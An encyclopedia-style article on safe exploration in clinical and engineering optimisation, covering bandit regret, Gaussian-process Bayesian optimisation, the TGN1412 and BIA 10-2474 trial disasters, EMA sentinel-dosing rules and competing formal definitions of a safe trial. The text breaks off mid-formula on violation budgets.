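# Safe exploration in clinical and engineering optimisation

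## Optimising by trial when each trial has a cost

Safe exploration is the search for a better treatment, dose or machine setting when the only way to learn what an option does is to try it, and the trial may injure someone or break something. The problem arises in clinical medicine, process and control engineering, and machine learning.

At every visit, a neurologist adjusting an implanted nerve stimulator has to test settings on the patient, which takes time and can cause harm. Deep brain stimulation sends pulses of current through electrodes to a target inside the brain, and it can help people with Parkinson's disease whose drugs no longer do enough. Louie, Petrucci and colleagues (2021) explain in *Semi-automated approaches to optimize deep brain stimulation parameters in Parkinson’s disease* that it works well only after a slow period of trial and error. In psychiatric uses, weeks can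 pass between changes of setting, and the clinician must rely on patients' noisy reports of how they feel, according to Nagrale, Yousefi and colleagues (2023) in *In silico development and validation of Bayesian methods for optimizing deep brain*. The systematic review *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* puts the typical adjustment period at one year, and counts between 10¹⁰ and 10³⁰ possible configurations for newer electrodes that can steer current in a chosen direction. Records from earlier patients narrow the choice but cannot determine the right setting, because people differ in their sensitivity. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025) warn in *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* that slightly too much current in the wrong place can start a seizure.

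A chemical engineer tuning a reactor is in much the same position. The Williams-Otto reactor, a standard test problem that *ECCBO* (2024) uses, turns two raw materials into two useful products through a series of reactions. The engineer wants the most valuable output, but the concentration of another component has to stay within a limit, and the limits that matter change with the feed rate. Without an accurate model of the plant, the engineer has to change the settings and observe the results.

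The same terms describe clinical and engineering optimisation. An evaluation is one real trial of a setting and its observed result. The objective function, f(x), gives the benefit of each setting x, such as symptom relief or product value. The safety function, g(x), gives a quantity, such as discomfort or reactor temperature, that has to stay on the right side of a limit called the safety threshold. Neither function is known beforehand, and each evaluation gives only a noisy reading at one point. An unverified option is a setting for which there is not yet evidence to bound the possible harm. It may be harmless, or even the best setting, so avoiding it can mean losing some benefit.

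The threshold applies during the search as well as at the end. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) describes tuning spinal cord stimulation for tetraplegic patients trying to regain their grip. Bad stimulation patterns are often painful and can hold back rehabilitation, so finding an excellent pattern on the last day would not have made up for the bad ones tried earlier.

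### Bandits and regret

Statisticians first studied trial-by-trial choice without any safety threshold. In *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another* (1933), William Thompson, a pathologist at Yale, worked out the probability that one treatment is better than another given the results so far. He defended "the use of data, however meagre, as a guide to action" when a decision cannot wait for more. The review *Machine learning applications in drug development* traces the idea of assigning treatments at random, in proportion to each one's probability of being best, to Thompson's paper. Machine learning researchers rediscovered the idea decades later and now call it Thompson sampling.

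The general problem is now named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits. In the multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler chooses which of several machines to play on each pull, without knowing their payout rates. Playing the machine with the best record so far is called exploitation, and playing another to learn more about it is called exploration. When the number of pulls is limited, more exploration leaves fewer pulls for exploitation.

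*Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* (Berry, 2025) illustrates the conflict with a trial of four patients. Two drugs have unknown success rates, and at the start every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely for each. The first patient takes drug 1 and recovers, so the second takes it too, but does not recover. Drug 1 now has one success and one failure, drug 2 is untested, and both have a predicted success rate of one half. The third patient has the same chance of recovery with either drug, but the choice affects the fourth patient. If the third patient takes drug 2, the fourth patient's chance of success is 0.583, compared with 0.55 if the third takes drug 1, because another result on drug 1 adds less to what the doctor already knows. The best rule gives an average success rate of 5/9 over the four patients, against 1/2 for any scheme that ignores earlier results. With 100 patients, the best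 rule's average rises to about 0.65.

The usual measure of such a rule is its regret, the benefit lost by not having used the best option from the start. If option i is worse than the best by Δᵢ on average, and the rule has used it Nᵢ(T) times in T trials, then

R(T) = Σᵢ Δᵢ Nᵢ(T).

An early form of this measure appears in a 1951 lecture by the statistician Herbert Robbins, published as *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (Robbins, 1952). Robbins considered two coins of unknown bias and a player who wins a dollar for each head. Picking one coin at random and sticking to it can cost up to 50 cents a toss compared with always using the better coin. Staying with a coin after heads and switching after tails cuts the worst case to about 17 cents. Robbins then gave a rule whose average loss approaches zero. The player reserves two sparse schedules of tosses, one for each coin,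 and on every other toss uses the coin with the better average so far. The reserved tosses continue indefinitely but make up an ever smaller share of the total.

### Why low regret can hide a disaster

Continuing to try the worse option does no damage when it costs a dollar, but it would matter a great deal if that option caused seizures. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that any method that performs reasonably across a class of problems must keep trying each inferior option, a number of times that grows with the logarithm of the total number of trials, T. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) gives the bound. For normally distributed results with a standard deviation of 1, it is roughly (2/Δ²) log T uses of an option that is worse by Δ. An option one standard deviation below the best would get about 14 trials in the first 1,000 and about 18 in the first 10,000.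 A method of this kind with low regret therefore keeps bad trials to a small share of the total but cannot eliminate them.

Good results can also offset terrible ones when performance is measured by regret. Suppose the best stimulator setting is worth 1 point per use, a familiar setting is worth 0.9, and a third, untried setting causes a seizure, scored at −20. A clinician who stays with the familiar setting for 1,000 uses has a regret of 100. One who tries the third setting once, causes the seizure, and uses the best setting for the other 999 has a regret of 21, which is a much better result by this measure.

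Giving the seizure a larger penalty does not reliably solve the problem. A score of −1,000 would reverse the ranking here, but not in a search twenty or a hundred times as long, because the effect of any single finite loss on the average shrinks towards zero as good results accumulate. Someone also has to choose the penalty, in units of symptom relief. In a trial with many patients, the later benefit also goes to people other than the one who had the seizure.

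Even where expected regret is a suitable measure, it can hide the risk of very bad runs. Fan and Glynn proved that methods tuned to minimise it have a heavy tail of such runs, with the chance of a regret larger than x falling only about as fast as 1/x. A very bad run most likely begins when the best option happens to do poorly in its first few trials, so the method stops choosing it and spends a long time on a worse one. Their remedy is to explore more, which makes the tail lighter. This is sound advice for slot machines, but where exploration itself causes harm, exploring more reduces the risk of staying with a worse option while increasing the harm from the trials.

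### Gaussian processes

A stimulator's current varies continuously, and nearby currents tend to have similar effects, so one evaluation gives some information about untried settings. The usual way to use this information is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a predicted value and an uncertainty for every setting. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) gives a full tutorial. The main component of a Gaussian process is its kernel, a formula for how strongly the values at two settings are correlated. In most kernels, the correlation is weaker the further apart the settings are.

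For example, a clinician measures relief in points. Before any trial, the predicted relief at every current is 0 points, with a standard deviation of 10. Measurement noise has a standard deviation of 5 points. The kernel gives the relief at two currents d milliamps apart a correlation of exp(−2d²), which is 0.61 at half a milliamp and 0.14 at one. The clinician tries 2.0 mA and records 12 points of relief.

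At 2.0 mA the prior variance is 100 and the noise variance is 25, so the measurement of 12 gets a weight of 100/125 = 0.8. The prediction therefore moves from 0 to 0.8 × 12 = 9.6. At other currents the prediction moves less, in proportion to their correlation with 2.0 mA.

| Current | Predicted relief after the trial | Uncertainty (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 mA | 9.6 | 4.5 |
| 2.5 mA | 5.8 | 8.4 |
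| 3.0 mA | 1.3 | 9.9 |
| 4.0 mA | 0.0 | 10.0 |

The single trial has more than halved the uncertainty at the tested current and reduced it slightly half a milliamp away. The clinician knows no more about 4.0 mA than before. These estimates depend on the kernel. If relief changed abruptly between 2.0 and 2.5 mA, the model would understate the uncertainty there, and the clinician could not detect the error from one measurement.

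### The Bayesian optimisation loop

Bayesian optimisation uses a model of this kind to choose the next evaluation. The experimenter runs a few initial trials, fits a Gaussian process to the results, and uses a formula called an acquisition function to score every untried setting. The experimenter then tries the setting with the highest score, adds the result to the data, and repeats the process from the fitting step until the budget runs out.

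The method needs few trials, which is its main attraction when each one takes a clinic visit or a day of plant time. The systematic review *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* reports that it found the best stimulator settings in 15 to 18 steps, compared with 25 for an exhaustive grid search. It can also run in real time. In *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement*, a computer updated the model after every response a rat made and reset the current before the next trial. In all six rats, the search settled on a current that shortened reaction times. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* describes how some clinics let patients compare each setting with the last when no single number captures the benefit.

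One of the simplest acquisition functions is the upper confidence bound, which adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the predicted value. With a multiple of 2, the currents in the table score 18.5 at 2.0 mA, 22.6 at 2.5, 21.2 at 3.0 and 20.0 at 4.0. The tested current, 2.0 mA, scores lowest despite its good result, below even 4.0 mA, for which there is no evidence. This is appropriate in ordinary optimisation, since an unknown setting might be excellent and a trial will show whether it is. But the formula counts uncertainty only as a chance of benefit. A current of 1.5 mA gets the same score as 2.5 mA because both are equally far from the tested current, and the calculation does not include the clinician's knowledge that the danger lies in the higher currents.

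Uncertainty pulls the search most strongly towards the edges of the range, where a setting has no tested neighbours on the far side. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge simulated a search over the strength and width of stimulation pulses, with effects as weak as those reported in real brain stimulation studies. All five acquisition functions they tested concentrated trials along the boundaries, where the setting either did nothing or provoked a bad reaction. This happened even though the simulation gave the optimiser the true safety limit and prevented it from exceeding that limit. They then changed the kernel so that the model had no uncertainty at the boundary, and warped the range so that the safety limit counted as a boundary. For the weakest effects, the best method's performance rose from 22% to 70% of the achievable benefit. The repair is useful to clinicians who know the safety limit, but it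 does not help to find an unknown one.

Even the first step of the loop can be hazardous, because experimenters commonly spread the initial trials at random or evenly over the whole range. Stenger and colleagues make an exception for cases that call for caution.

### From treatment allocation to AI safety

Clinical trials were the textbook motivation for bandit theory for decades before trial designers made much use of it. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, found that designers had applied little of the theory. One obstacle they named was low statistical power, meaning a weak ability to detect real differences between treatments. Berry began urging the approach on trialists in the 1970s and says he "failed miserably" at first, but he now describes fifteen actual trials that drew on it.

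Engineers came to the subject differently, through Bayesian optimisation. Stenger and colleagues trace the method back to 1964. They date its first use on robot hardware to 2007, when researchers tuned a robot's gait, and the first use in robotics of versions with a safety threshold to 2016.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a widely read research agenda, listed safe exploration among its problems for learning systems that act in the world. It criticised common exploration rules for making no attempt to avoid danger, since they either act at random or treat untried actions optimistically. These rules can crash a robot helicopter, whereas in a video game the worst outcome is a low score. Designers can program in an escape manoeuvre when only a few things can go wrong and they know all of them, which is unlikely for a system running a power grid. The agenda's suggestions included judging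 a system by its worst performance instead of its average, learning from expert demonstrations or in simulation, and exploring only where a trusted controller could still recover. Safe variants of Bayesian optimisation have since run on quadrotors, industrial drives and legged robots. However, most applications set the width of their safety margins by rule of thumb, and Stenger and colleagues note that this often invalidates the mathematical guarantee.

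## The harm a single trial can do

A single score, such as the −20 for a seizure in the earlier example, leaves out much of what makes a bad evaluation harmful. An injury can be permanent or stay hidden for months. The same dose can hurt one person badly and another only slightly. The injured person may have had nothing to gain from the result, and the experimenter may have exposed several people before the first falls ill. The first human trial of the antibody TGN1412, in London in 2006, had most of these features.

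### TGN1412: the dose

The drug company TeGenero developed TGN1412 for leukaemia and autoimmune disease. TGN1412 is a monoclonal antibody, a manufactured protein that attaches to one chosen target, in this case CD28, a receptor on the immune system's T cells. T cells normally need another signal besides the one from CD28 before they multiply, but TGN1412 could activate them by itself. TeGenero expected it to act mainly on regulatory T cells, which restrain the rest of the immune system. It based this expectation on rodent studies, although most human T cells carry CD28. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) suggests that the failure to explain this surprising selectivity may have been the root cause of what followed.

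TeGenero derived the starting dose from tests on macaque monkeys. Sims sets out the steps in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*. The macaques showed no adverse effect at 50 mg per kilogram of body weight, which is equivalent to 16 mg/kg in a person after adjusting for body surface area. The customary safety factor of ten would have allowed 1.6 mg/kg, but the company divided by 160 to get 0.1 mg/kg, one five-hundredth of the macaque dose.

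The dose looks far less cautious when the calculation starts from human cells. For a man of 70 kg, 0.1 mg/kg is 7 mg, which gives a concentration of 18.7 nanomoles per litre in 2.5 litres of blood plasma. About 17.8 of that stays unattached once the drug has bound to its receptors. The antibody fills half the receptors at a free concentration of 1.88, so the share it fills at this dose is

17.8 / (17.8 + 1.88) ≈ 0.90.

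A starting dose that fills 90% of the receptors can be reasonable for a drug that blocks them. For a drug that activates them, Sims suggests staying below 10%, which means a dose of about 0.001 mg/kg for TGN1412. A second estimate, based on the lowest concentration at which the mouse antibody from which TGN1412 was developed made human T cells multiply, is about 0.003 mg/kg. The volunteers received 100 times the first estimate and about 30 times the second.

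### TGN1412: the morning of 13 March 2006

Eight healthy men took part, in a unit that the research contractor Parexel ran on the grounds of Northwick Park Hospital. Six received the drug and two a placebo. Staff began at 8:00 and started a new infusion every ten minutes, each lasting three to six minutes. The sixth man to get the drug received it at 9:00. Later groups were to receive 0.5, 2 and 5 mg/kg, with at least 14 days of observation between groups.

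Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), the hospital doctors who took over the men's care, describe the reaction in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*. Severe headaches began in five of the six between 50 and 90 minutes after infusion, and all six had back pain within 95 minutes. Blood pressure fell after three and a half to five hours, and temperatures rose to about 40 °C. One man's breathing began to fail at five hours. Between 12 and 16 hours after infusion, the men went into intensive care with lung injury, failing kidneys and a clotting disorder. Their T cells had released large amounts of cytokines, the proteins immune cells use to signal to one another. An outside laboratory was analysing the blood samples, so the trial's staff did not have the results while the men were getting worse.

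All six survived, after spending 4 to 21 days in intensive care. According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Duff reports on clinical trial safety* (2006), surgeons had to amputate fingers and toes.

### One volunteer instead of six

St. Clair points out in *The calm after the cytokine storm* that a longer wait after the first infusion would have spared the other five men. The wait needed depends on which symptom would have made the doctors stop. Back pain came 57 to 95 minutes after infusion and the fall in blood pressure after 210 to 280 minutes. The table gives rough estimates, based on these times, of how many men would have received the drug by the time the first one showed each sign.

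| Time between doses of the drug | Doctors stop at back pain | Doctors stop at the fall in blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 minutes (the actual schedule) | 5 or 6 | 6 |
| 2 hours | 1 | 2 or 3 |
| 1 day | 1 | 1 |

Staff alertness alone would have helped little on the actual schedule. Attarwala (2010), in *TGN1412*, writes that the first man was already unwell when staff infused the last one, which the recorded times barely allow. A day between infusions would have been enough even if doctors had been slow to react, but a two-hour gap would have been enough only if someone had treated back pain in a healthy young man as a reason to stop.

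The first man to receive the drug spent seven days in intensive care, so one serious injury would have happened anyway at this dose. The fourth man became the most ill and stayed 21 days.

Dosing a single person first can show that a drug is dangerous, despite the objection that one result proves nothing statistically. In the Royal Statistical Society's figures, all six treated men reacted and neither of the two on placebo did. By a standard test, that split would occur by chance once in 28 times, which is weak evidence. Yet nobody doubted that the drug was to blame, because people on placebo almost never suffer organ failure and the timing fitted. The same reasoning would have worked if only one man had been treated.

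### Why the macaques misled

*Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* found that the outer part of CD28 was identical to the human version in all 25 monkeys whose gene was sequenced, and that the antibody attached to monkey and human T cells about equally well. These findings contradicted St. Clair's report of a four-amino-acid difference in the outer part, and ruled out the obvious suspicion that the antibody did not attach properly in macaques because their CD28 differs from the human receptor.

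The more likely explanation is that the two species carry the receptor on different cells. Human effector memory T cells, which respond quickly to an infection the body has had before, have CD28, but the corresponding macaque cells lack it. The 2026 review *Beyond Body Weight* attributes the failure to this difference, though *Living in LALA land*, a review of antibody design, adds that researchers seem to have underestimated the role of the antibody's other end, which attaches to different receptors.

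If the dangerous cells could not respond in macaques, no safety factor could have made the calculation reliable. Dividing by 160 allows for people being up to 160 times as sensitive as monkeys, but the dose monkeys tolerated gives no information about the dose at which people start to have a reaction that monkeys cannot have.

Tests on human cells could have revealed the danger beforehand. After the trial, researchers dried the antibody onto plates and added blood cells. Human cells released large amounts of inflammatory cytokines, but macaque cells did not. St. Clair notes that TeGenero's application conspicuously lacked information about the antibody's effects on human T cells. An immunologist had told the ethics committee that a cytokine reaction was unlikely but possible. The committee approved the trial without asking about the ten-minute gap.

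### What makes an evaluation costly

The most obvious harm is irreversible injury. If a patient's stimulator causes discomfort, a clinician can turn down the current, but no one can restore an amputated finger. An engineer who runs a reactor slightly too hot may lose a batch of product. If the reaction runs away and bursts the vessel, the engineer also loses the plant and any chance to use what was learned from the trial.

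Delayed harm is harder to guard against, because the trial looks safe while the damage is under way. Attarwala gives the example of fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B. Animals had tolerated doses a hundred times higher than the human one, and a pilot study of 43 patients, treated for two or four weeks, showed no liver damage on first examination. In the thirteenth week of the next study, one patient's liver suddenly began to fail. The investigators stopped the drug for everyone, but seven more patients developed severe liver damage. Five of them died and two survived only with transplants. The drug had been building up in the DNA of the patients' cells and disrupting their mitochondria, the parts that supply energy. In engineering, a faster setting can pass every check on the day but still start a fatigue crack that breaks a turbine blade months later.

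People also respond differently to the same dose. The London volunteers all had the same dose for their weight, but only two of the six needed mechanical ventilation. With a drug that had milder effects, some of them might have felt nothing. If a dose harms one person in ten, testing it on one volunteer will miss the harm 90% of the time, and testing it on six will miss it 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Machines of the same model also vary, through wear and manufacturing tolerances, so a controller setting that works smoothly on one motor may make another oscillate.

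The person at risk does not always share in the benefit. A patient who undergoes a search for the right stimulator current may go home with a better setting. Healthy volunteers get payment, some knowledge of research and the satisfaction of helping, and the Royal Statistical Society concludes that the risks to them must therefore be minimal. Whether they may accept larger risks is a separate ethical dispute. In engineering, a family living beside a chemical plant may similarly be at risk while the plant's operator looks for a more profitable temperature.

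The last problem, exposing several subjects to the same unknown risk at once, is the easiest to avoid. The investigators who dosed six men within an hour harmed all six and learned little more than they would have from dosing one. A carmaker that sends a new battery-charging limit to every vehicle overnight takes the same risk, because a fault that one car would have revealed would affect the whole fleet.

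Avoiding this harm takes time. The Royal Statistical Society proposed treating volunteers in pairs, one on the drug and one on placebo, with a "proper interval" before the next pair, long enough for problems to emerge. Six pairs need five intervals, which add less than a week if a day is enough for each. For a drug like fialuridine, each interval would have to be 13 weeks, and the six pairs would take more than a year.

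### BIA 10-2474, Rennes, 2016

Ten years after the London trial, a healthy volunteer died in a first-in-human trial in Rennes, France. The drug, BIA 10-2474, blocked the enzyme fatty acid amide hydrolase. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* records that the man went into hospital with neurological symptoms and died a week later. Five other volunteers needed hospital treatment, according to Research Professional News' *Guidance for early clinical trials changed following death* (2017). Investigators found faults in how the trial was run, although it had complied with the existing rules.

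The trial had raised doses over successive groups, and the death came in the stage at which volunteers took the drug repeatedly. Jung, Braun and Wensing (2020), in *Safety of healthy subjects in first-in-human multiple-dose studies*, give accumulation as a reason for particular care at that stage. If half of the drug in the body remains a day later, the amount present after each daily dose climbs towards twice a single dose, and if 80% remains, towards five times. Damage can accumulate in the same way even when the drug itself does not. Repeated doses may therefore be unsafe for the next group even if an earlier group tolerated one dose, or several smaller ones.

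### The European rules

After the London trial, the British government convened an expert group under Gordon Duff, a professor of medicine. The group advised giving the first dose of a potentially high-risk drug to only one person and waiting before treating anyone else, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. The European Medicines Agency, which regulates medicines for the European Union, issued its first guideline on such trials in 2007 and revised it after the death in Rennes. The revision extended the guidance to trials that combine several stages under one plan (van Gerven and Bonelli, 2018, *Commentary on the EMA Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks*). It took effect in February 2018, and the agency's web page for the guideline, *Strategies to identify and mitigate risks*, still listed it as current in August 2026.

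The best-known change concerns the starting dose. The minimum anticipated biological effect level, or MABEL, is the lowest dose likely to have any measurable effect in people. Sims put it at about 0.001 mg/kg for TGN1412. The European Medicines Agency's revised *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) lets a company work from the MABEL, from the dose expected to have a useful effect, or from the highest dose that did not harm animals, depending on how uncertain the evidence is. *Beyond Body Weight* describes the guideline as mandating MABEL-based doses for high-risk biological drugs, which is stricter than the actual text. For healthy volunteers, the starting dose should normally give an exposure below the one at which the drug is expected to be active, and a safety factor usually lowers it further.

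A low starting dose protects only the first group, because, as Sims points out, the doses will eventually enter the active range however low they begin. The guideline therefore also calls for a stated limit on the size of each increase, with smaller steps where the effect rises steeply with dose, and for a maximum exposure fixed in advance. It rules out raising the dose in healthy volunteers until they can no longer tolerate it, although that is the usual approach with cancer drugs.

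Sentinel dosing is the rule that would have mattered most in London. One volunteer in each new group receives the drug before the others, if necessary alongside one on placebo, and the investigators review the results before treating anyone else. Staggering leaves a gap between later volunteers too. Under the guideline, a sentinel is expected for repeated doses as well as single ones, and a company that wants to do without must justify it scientifically. There is no minimum wait, because the right length depends on how the drug behaves and how much is unknown about it. That flexibility is sensible, given the difference between TGN1412 and fialuridine, but it leaves the company to propose the length of the wait, which is the most important number, and a company that misunderstands its drug may get it wrong.

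Stopping rules define in advance when dosing must end. In healthy volunteers, they must at least end it after one serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or two severe but non-serious reactions in the same group. A group may not repeat a dose that has triggered a rule against further increases. Before moving to the next group, investigators must review the combined results of all earlier groups, including problems that appeared after the previous decision. If investigators had waited a day after dosing the sentinel volunteer, these rules would have ended the TGN1412 trial before anyone else received the drug.

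### How often volunteers come to harm

The London and Rennes trials are famous partly because such disasters are rare. Jung and colleagues pooled data from the first repeated-dose trials of 12 drugs, mostly for heart and circulatory disease, that Bayer tested between 2006 and 2019. The trials enrolled 496 healthy men, of whom 370 took a drug and 126 took a placebo, for 5 to 21 days.

| | Drug (370 men) | Placebo (126 men) |
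|---|---|---|
| Any adverse event | 62.4% | 49.2% |
| Worst event moderate | 4.9% | 4.0% |
| Worst event severe | 0 | 1 man (planned surgery) |
| Serious event judged due to the drug | 0 | 0 |

Almost half the men on placebo reported an adverse event, and headache was the most common complaint overall. A sentinel's early symptoms can therefore be hard to interpret, and the London volunteers' headaches would not have stood out at first. Adverse events became more common as doses rose, from 53.5% of men at the lowest step to 74.6% at the fourth. The only serious event on an active drug was a fainting episode in a man who turned out to have fainted repeatedly before.

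The figures are reassuring about these drugs, but they put only a weak limit on the chance of a disaster. With no serious drug reactions among 370 men, the true rate could be as high as 0.8%, or about 1 in 125, at 95% confidence. That limit is too low if the danger lies in the drug, because men who take the same drug are not independent tests of it. The chance that a new drug will cause a disaster like TGN1412's has to be estimated from the 12 drugs, and no disasters in 12 is compatible with a true rate of up to 22%. The true rate is surely far lower, but these trials cannot show that.

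Jung and colleagues, all Bayer employees, acknowledge that their sample is too small to reveal unlikely side effects and that most of the 12 drugs acted on blood vessels in similar ways. All 12 were small molecules, whereas TGN1412 was an antibody. In 2006, British regulators reviewed the 40 first-in-human antibody trials they had approved since May 2004. The Royal Statistical Society asked regulators to help companies pool their records of serious reactions, with healthy volunteers counted separately from patients and biological drugs separately from chemical ones.

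## What it means to call a trial safe

The stopping rules in the European guideline protect each volunteer. Researchers also describe mathematical methods for choosing the next trial as safe, but they use the word for at least six different conditions. A search can satisfy one while badly violating another.

In the table, g(x) is the safety function, where lower values are better, and h is the safety threshold. The setting used in trial t is xₜ, and x* is the setting recommended at the end. Cₜ is the harm that actually occurs in trial t, which varies by chance around g(xₜ). Rₜ is the benefit from trial t, and Sₜ is the benefit the standard option would have given. P stands for probability, E for an average over chance variation, and δ for a small probability chosen in advance.

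| Condition | Formula | Harm it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable final answer | P(g(x*) ≤ h) ≥ 1 − δ | Any number of harmful trials during the search |
| Every evaluation acceptable | g(xₜ) ≤ h for every t | Outcomes above h, if results vary around g |
| Average cost within the limit | E[Cₜ] ≤ h for every t | Frequent outcomes above h, if results vary widely |
| Realised cost within the limit | P(Cₜ ≤ h) ≥ 1 − δ for every t | Outcomes above h in a share δ of trials |
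| Failure budget | Number of trials with Cₜ > h is at most B | B failures, however severe |
| Conservative bandit | R₁ + … + Rₜ ≥ (1 − α)(S₁ + … + Sₜ) for every t | One severe harm, if earlier results were good enough |

### The final answer or every trial

Constrained Bayesian optimisation applies the threshold only to the setting it finally recommends. *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (Gelbart, Snoek and Adams, 2014) gives the example of a company that wants a cookie with fewer calories that at least 95% of tasters still like. Taste tests are noisy and cannot establish the exact percentage, so the company accepts a recipe once it is confident enough that the recipe meets the 95% mark. The other recipes it tests along the way can fall below that mark.

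The method scores each untried recipe by multiplying its expected improvement by the probability that it will pass. A recipe expected to save 50 calories, with a 20% chance of passing, scores 10, so it beats a recipe that is certain to pass but would save only 8. This is a sensible way to develop cookies, but if failing meant a seizure, the method would pick a setting with an 80% chance of causing one.

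Gelbart and colleagues treat explosions differently. If a chemist knows that certain mixtures explode, the search should exclude them from the start, because finding the boundary by experiment could cause an explosion. This works only for dangers the chemist already knows about.

Safe Bayesian optimisation requires every evaluation to meet the safety threshold. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues set out this requirement in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* for uses such as therapies that must keep patients comfortable and robots that could damage themselves. The search starts from a set of settings known to be safe, and it may try only settings that can be certified as safe from the evidence so far. It may therefore never reach an excellent setting that lies beyond a dangerous region.

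The same division exists in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error which sequence of actions earns the most reward. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) recorded when each published method guarantees safety. Of the 17 studies they list of methods that learn from live trials and limit the average total cost, only one offers a guarantee during training. The others offer one after training or none at all. Of the eight studies that require the cost to stay below a fixed limit at every step, seven offer a guarantee during training. When a developer calls a learning method safe, the word may therefore apply only to the finished system.

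### Average and realised cost

Suppose a dose has a mean toxicity of 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the limit is 1.0. The dose is safe on average because its mean is below the limit. But the limit is only half a standard deviation above the mean, so if toxicity is normally distributed, about 31% of patients will exceed it. Benefit often rises with dose, so a search constrained only by the average could raise the dose until the mean reached 1.0, at which point half the patients would exceed the limit.

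Under the realised-cost condition with δ at 5%, the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations must not exceed 1.0. For this dose the sum is 1.46, so the dose is too high. If the mean and standard deviation both shrink in proportion to the dose, a patient can have at most 69% of it. With δ at 1% the limit falls to 58%, and with δ at zero the patient can have none, because a normal distribution has no upper limit.

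The right safety condition depends on the source of the variation. If a reactor is at a safe temperature and a faulty reading puts it two degrees too high, the error harms nobody, and the average of many readings is a better guide than any one of them. But if toxicity itself varies from patient to patient, every high value means a patient was harmed. Limiting the average over time is an even weaker condition than limiting the average for each trial. Toxicities that alternate between 0.4 and 1.6 average 1.0, so a limit of 1.0 on the long-run average would allow a search that harms every second patient.

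Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, developed a method that limits the realised cost. In their model, each patient arrives with a set of measurements, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, and the method chooses a dose between zero and a maximum. The benefit, the toxicity and the chance variation in both all grow with the dose, along a curve known beforehand. The method estimates from past results how the measurements relate to benefit and toxicity. It then assumes the highest plausible benefit and the highest plausible toxicity, and chooses the dose with the greatest estimated benefit that satisfies

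s × (m + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ h.

Here s is the strength of the dose on the known curve, from 0 to 1, m is the highest plausible mean toxicity at full dose, and κ is an upper bound on the spread. A dose of zero always satisfies the formula, so nobody has to supply an initial safe set.

The formula works for any distribution whose extreme values become rare at least as quickly as those of a normal distribution. This generality makes it more cautious. For the dose in the example, with δ at 5% and the mean and spread already known, the formula allows 56% of the dose instead of 69%. If toxicity is normally distributed, the true chance of exceeding the limit at that dose is about 0.7%.

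Dragazis and Pacchiano compared their method with one that limits only the expected cost in each round, at ten thresholds. Their method exceeded the threshold in 0.02% of rounds at every threshold. The expected-cost method exceeded it in 23.9% of rounds at the strictest threshold and 13.2% at the loosest. As they acknowledge, the expected-cost method was not designed to limit realised costs, so the comparison mainly shows how much the choice of condition matters. They do not state which δ produced the 0.02%. Their regret figures compare the method with the best rule that obeys the same condition, so these figures leave out the benefit lost by adopting the stricter condition.

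The real-world data came from NASA's records of ageing lithium-ion batteries, not from patients. Current represented the dose, change in voltage the benefit, and temperature the toxicity. Dragazis and Pacchiano fitted a linear model to about half the records and treated it as the true relationship when they tested the method on the rest. The test therefore could not show how the method performs when the real relationship is not linear, which is a serious risk with a new drug.

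### Risk per trial and risk per run

Small risks add up over a long search. If each of 100 independent trials has a 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

To keep the risk for the whole run at 5%, the experimenter would have to limit the risk in each trial to about 0.05%. Even at the 0.02% rate in the battery and dosing study, 10,000 rounds would produce about two violations on average, with an 86% chance of at least one if the rounds were independent.

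Wachi and colleagues use Boole's inequality to relate the risk of each trial to the risk of the whole run. The chance that at least one trial fails is never more than the sum of the trials' separate chances of failure, whether or not the trials are independent. An experimenter can therefore control the run's risk simply by dividing the total allowance equally among the planned trials. The resulting limit on each trial is often stricter than necessary, but the run's risk is hard to calculate directly.

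Trials that rely on the same model are rarely independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong and all 100 trials fail, and that otherwise none do. Each trial still has a 1% risk, and the expected number of failures is still one. But the chance of any failure over the run is 1% instead of 63%, and a bad run harms 100 people instead of one or two. Reporting only the risk of at least one failure would make this search look much safer than the one with independent trials.

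A patient's risk also depends on how many of the trials that patient undergoes. If 100 patients each undergo one trial, each faces a 1% risk, and the 63% is the chance that at least one of them will be harmed. If one patient tries 100 stimulator settings, that patient faces the 63% risk.

### Failure budgets

Some failures do little enough harm to be allowed on purpose. *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (Marco, von Rohr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child learning to ride a bike, who falls several times without serious injury and learns from each fall. The paper's method takes a fixed number of permitted failures and adjusts its risk-taking to that number. If no failures are permitted, the problem is close to safe Bayesian optimisation, and if the number is unlimited, it is constrained Bayesian optimisation.

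A plain count treats a grazed knee and a broken leg alike. Xu, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *VABO*, instead charge each violation according to its size:

Σₜ c(max(g(xₜ) − h, 0)) ≤ B,

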